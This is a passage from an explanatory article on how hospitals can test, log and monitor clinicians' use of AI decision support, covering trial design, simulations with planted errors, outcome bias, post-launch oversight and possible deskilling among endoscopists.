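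How the hospital divides cases between the arms also matters. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, discuss a Wisconsin trial in which a judge saw an algorithm's risk score only for even-numbered cases. They argue that someone who gets advice in only some cases may ignore it in order to treat every case consistently, so the trial could underestimate the effect of showing the score every time. They tested this with mathematical models and existing trial data and did not observe clinicians. A hospital can avoid the problem by keeping each clinician in one arm for the whole trial, but it will then need more clinicians, because differences between individuals will make the comparison less precise.

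The simulation should include more wrong outputs than the ward would see. An AI that is right 90 percent of the time gives a clinician only six wrong outputs in 60 cases, too few to show how she handles them. If a quarter of the outputs are wrong, she gets 15. The AI's real errors from the silent stage are a better source than invented ones. Raji and Liu also model people who follow advice less as they see more of its errors. If clinicians behave like that, the added errors would make them more skeptical in the simulation than on the ward. Withholding the correct answers until the end should reduce this effect.

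With so many added errors, the raw score in the simulation doesn't predict accuracy on the ward. The hospital should instead measure how often clinicians accept right and wrong advice that contradicts them, then apply those rates to the counts from the silent stage. If they accept 50 percent of the right advice and 20 percent of the wrong advice, the prediction is:

(780 + 0.5 × 120 + 0.8 × 80) ÷ 1,000 = 90.4 percent

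That result is for Ward A. With Ward B's rates, the prediction is 82.4 percent, and the hospital would know not to launch the system in that form.

All of this requires the hospital to establish the right answers without relying on the AI. An expert panel that has seen the AI's output may be biased toward it. A single clinician's answer is also a poor standard. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI extracted quality measures from hospital records, and nearly half of its disagreements with human staff were due to the staff's mistakes.

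A single hospital can detect a large harm more easily than a small benefit. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between Wards A and B, it needs about 280 decisions in each arm. To have the same chance of detecting an improvement from 88 to 90 percent, which is larger than most explanations have achieved, it needs about 3,800 in each arm. In practice it would need more, because decisions by the same clinician tend to be similar.

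### Why planted errors belong in a simulation

A more realistic test would insert false outputs into clinicians' ordinary work, but this is hard to justify with real patients. A false "no pneumonia" result could delay antibiotics for someone who gains nothing from the test and never agreed to it. The software could correct the output as soon as the doctor had decided, but in an emergency that might be too late, and a colleague might already have acted on it. Doctors who discovered the deception might also start to doubt genuine warnings.

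Hospitals have a good reason to test their clinicians, because the AI's real errors already reach patients, who are less protected if clinicians are never tested. But a simulation can provide most of the same information as a test during patient care, without the risk.

Airport security offers a partial precedent for testing people at work. Software adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags to check whether screeners notice them, and missing one endangers nobody. The medical equivalent is to add a fictitious patient to the reading list, which is much easier to defend than showing clinicians a false AI output about a real patient. Reading the fictitious case still takes time away from real patients, and somebody has to make sure that nobody acts on the result.

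In a simulation, the hospital can tell clinicians in advance that some outputs will be wrong, without revealing which, and discuss the errors with them afterwards. It should also promise not to use individual scores for discipline, or clinicians may override anything that looks like a planted error. Forewarned clinicians are probably more alert than they would be at the end of a shift. A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one, because clinicians who miss errors in the simulation will probably miss at least as many on the ward.

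### What to log after launch

Once the system is in use, the hospital can study the errors that the AI makes by itself. For the man recovering from bowel surgery in the earlier example, the log might look like this:

| What to log | Entry | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| First judgment | "Stable", 14:10 | Whether the AI changed the doctor's mind |
| AI output and model version | High risk within 8 hours, version 4.2 | Whether an update made the AI worse |
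| Layers opened | Main reason, source data | Whether anyone looks at the evidence |
| Time taken | 50 seconds | Whether she had time to review it |
| Final decision | No escalation, recount breathing in 30 minutes | Whether she followed the AI, and what she did instead |
| Reason | Nurse counted just after he had walked | What information the AI lacked |
| Outcome | Well 8 hours later | Who was right |

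Most of these entries are hard to interpret on their own. A clinician who took fifty seconds may have been checking carefully or may have been interrupted by a phone call. Poursoltan and colleagues suggest logging clinicians' edits to AI-drafted text, but warn that a lack of edits may reflect either a good draft or a careless reader.

Asking for a reason can also distort the decision. If doctors have to give one only when they override the AI, agreeing is quicker. Asking for reasons in a random sample of agreements as well would reduce the incentive to agree and might show why doctors follow wrong advice.

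Somebody has to read the log and act on it. Luckraj, a former chief medical officer of Healthdirect Australia, told Pulse+IT that feedback from clinicians' overrides was among the most valuable forms of governance at a national virtual care service with AI triage. Organizational support for using this feedback may be uncommon. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalyzed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands, and the clinicians described limited legal and organizational support for dealing with errors.

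Successful treatment can make an AI look less accurate in the log than it was. Suppose 60 of 100 flagged patients would deteriorate without help, and doctors who act on the alerts prevent half of those cases. Only 30 patients then deteriorate, so the AI seems to have been right about 30 patients instead of 60. Poursoltan and colleagues warn that hospitals could mistake this for a decline in the model. They prefer a randomized comparison to test whether the whole arrangement helps patients. If that isn't feasible, a hospital can introduce the system on different wards at different times, or compare patients whose risk scores fall just above and just below the alert threshold.

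### Patients whose outcome nobody learns

The outcome is the hardest entry to fill in, because a clinician who clears a patient usually cancels the test that would have shown whether that decision was right. Suppose an AI flags 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the disease. Clinicians uphold 400 of the flags, and tests find the disease in 140 of those patients. They override the other 600 flags. Sixty of those patients have the disease, but only ten return with symptoms within a year.

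| | If all cleared patients who don't return count as healthy | If patients with no known outcome are left out | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides that were right | 98% (590 of 600) | 0% (0 of 10) | 90% (540 of 600) |
| Flagged patients with disease whom clinicians caught | 93% (140 of 150) | 93% (140 of 150) | 70% (140 of 200) |
| AI flags that were right | 15% (150 of 1,000) | 37% (150 of 410) | 20% (200 of 1,000) |

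The first method overstates the clinicians' performance and understates the AI's. The second overstates the AI's performance, and every override it includes with a known outcome is a mistake. Neither method shows that clinicians dismissed 60 of the 200 patients who had the disease.

Longer follow-up helps, which is why the 39 months in the London mammography study were valuable. A hospital that can't wait could offer a follow-up test to a random sample of the patients whom clinicians cleared. If it tested 100 of the 600, it would expect to find about ten with the disease and would estimate 60 in total, with a 95 percent interval from about 30 to 105. The test has to be safe enough to justify in people who are probably healthy, so another scan may be acceptable where a biopsy is not. The sample should also include patients whom neither the AI nor the clinician flagged, because any cases that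 both missed are in that group.

These methods are not yet routine. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* lists how to audit AI with delayed or sparse outcomes as an open research question.

### Do these measures miss how clinicians use advice?

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that researchers put too much weight on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's task, and call this a "trap". Clinicians often follow part of a recommendation, or take an idea from it and do something else, and a count of acceptances and rejections can't capture that. Experiments may also give the AI a role it wouldn't have on the ward, where its advice might appear only after the doctor has placed an order. The AI's task may be only a small part of the clinician's job, and even a wrong diagnosis from the AI could prompt a useful test or an earlier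 follow-up. Clinicians also find unplanned uses for the AI, such as using its explanation to justify a decision to a colleague.

The objection about partial reliance holds for many treatment decisions. If a doctor intends to give 6 units of insulin, the AI recommends 10 and she gives 8, a strict count records an override even though the advice moved her halfway. In the sepsis experiment described earlier, doctors who modified a bad recommendation often ended up with one of the best plans. For such decisions, a hospital should log the plan itself and judge it by the patient's outcome. The objection matters less for decisions after a mammogram, where a woman is either recalled or not.

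The remaining points are good reasons to test AI in realistic work and to measure more than agreement. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest, for example, having radiologists write their diagnoses in free text, as they would for a real patient. They don't propose abandoning measures of reliance, which a hospital needs if it counts on clinicians to catch the AI's errors. An AI that improves conversations with patients may still lead doctors to miss cancers. The paper gives examples of overlooked benefits but doesn't measure how much patients gain from them. A hospital that thinks wrong advice leads to useful tests can check by counting those tests and recording what they found.

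### Does anyone keep watching?

Published studies of clinical AI rarely describe continuing oversight by clinicians. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a review of deployments across 12 studies. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the system after launch.

Yesil concludes that oversight "vanishes" once the software goes live, which is more than the review can show. A hospital may have a monitoring committee that its published paper doesn't mention. Twelve studies is also a small sample, so even if every report were complete, as many as a quarter of similar deployments could have such oversight.

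At least one project combines controlled experiments, live feedback from clinicians and technical monitoring in one continuous system. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes the project, an AI agent built into electronic health records, and presents the combination as the first in the literature, which fits the review's general picture. It also describes another project that monitored AI note-taking software across 8,527 patient encounters, and measured documentation time and burnout but not whether the notes were accurate.

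The available guidance may be partly to blame. Many guidelines cover how to develop and evaluate decision-support software, but Evans (2026) finds limitations in how they deal with clinicians' involvement. UK radiology departments have better guidance in the Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, which gives step-by-step instructions.

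### Are clinicians losing the skill they need?

Clinicians can correct an AI only while they can still judge a case without it. In a survey of US health workers reported by Scientific American, 77 percent of physicians and 70 percent of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence of such a loss.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers that introduced an AI for detecting polyps. The study measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in colonoscopies performed without the AI. The rate was 28.4 percent in 795 procedures during the three months before the AI arrived and 22.4 percent in 648 procedures during the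 three months after. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for other factors, including patients' age and sex.

After AI was introduced, the centers randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. Doctors are therefore unlikely to have skewed the later figure by saving the AI for harder cases. But the comparison between the two periods was not randomized, and *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that seasonal variation or a change in patients could also explain the drop. The published interval matches a calculation that treats all 1,443 procedures as independent. Because only 19 doctors performed them, the true uncertainty may be greater.

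Budzyń and Romańczyk said in comments published by The Hospitalist that the drop appeared in several centers and among most of the endoscopists. They take this as a sign of a real change in behavior. Levartovsky and Kopylov replied to the study by letter, as did van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). A later commentary, *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, advises caution in interpreting the findings.

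Three months seems a short time for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose an ability. They may have searched less carefully because they had become used to a system that pointed out polyps. The study can't show which happened. If their attention slipped, regular sessions without AI might restore it, whereas a real loss of ability would require retraining.

A loss of skill could easily look like growing trust in the AI. Suppose Ward A's clinicians used to make 20 of the AI's 100 errors themselves and now make 60, but still handle disagreements with the AI the same way. Their overrides fall from 124 to 92. Final accuracy falls from 90.4 to 87.2 percent, which is worse than the AI alone, even though they overrule no more of its correct answers than before.

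The log of first judgments would show this decline if clinicians still record their judgments before they see the AI's output. Hospitals that show the AI's answer before clinicians make a judgment need another check, such as a yearly test on stored cases without AI. For colonoscopy, they could track the share of procedures that find at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more, the measure used in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a prospective trial from Norway. This measure substitutes for the adenoma rate, and a hospital could calculate it separately for procedures with and without AI.
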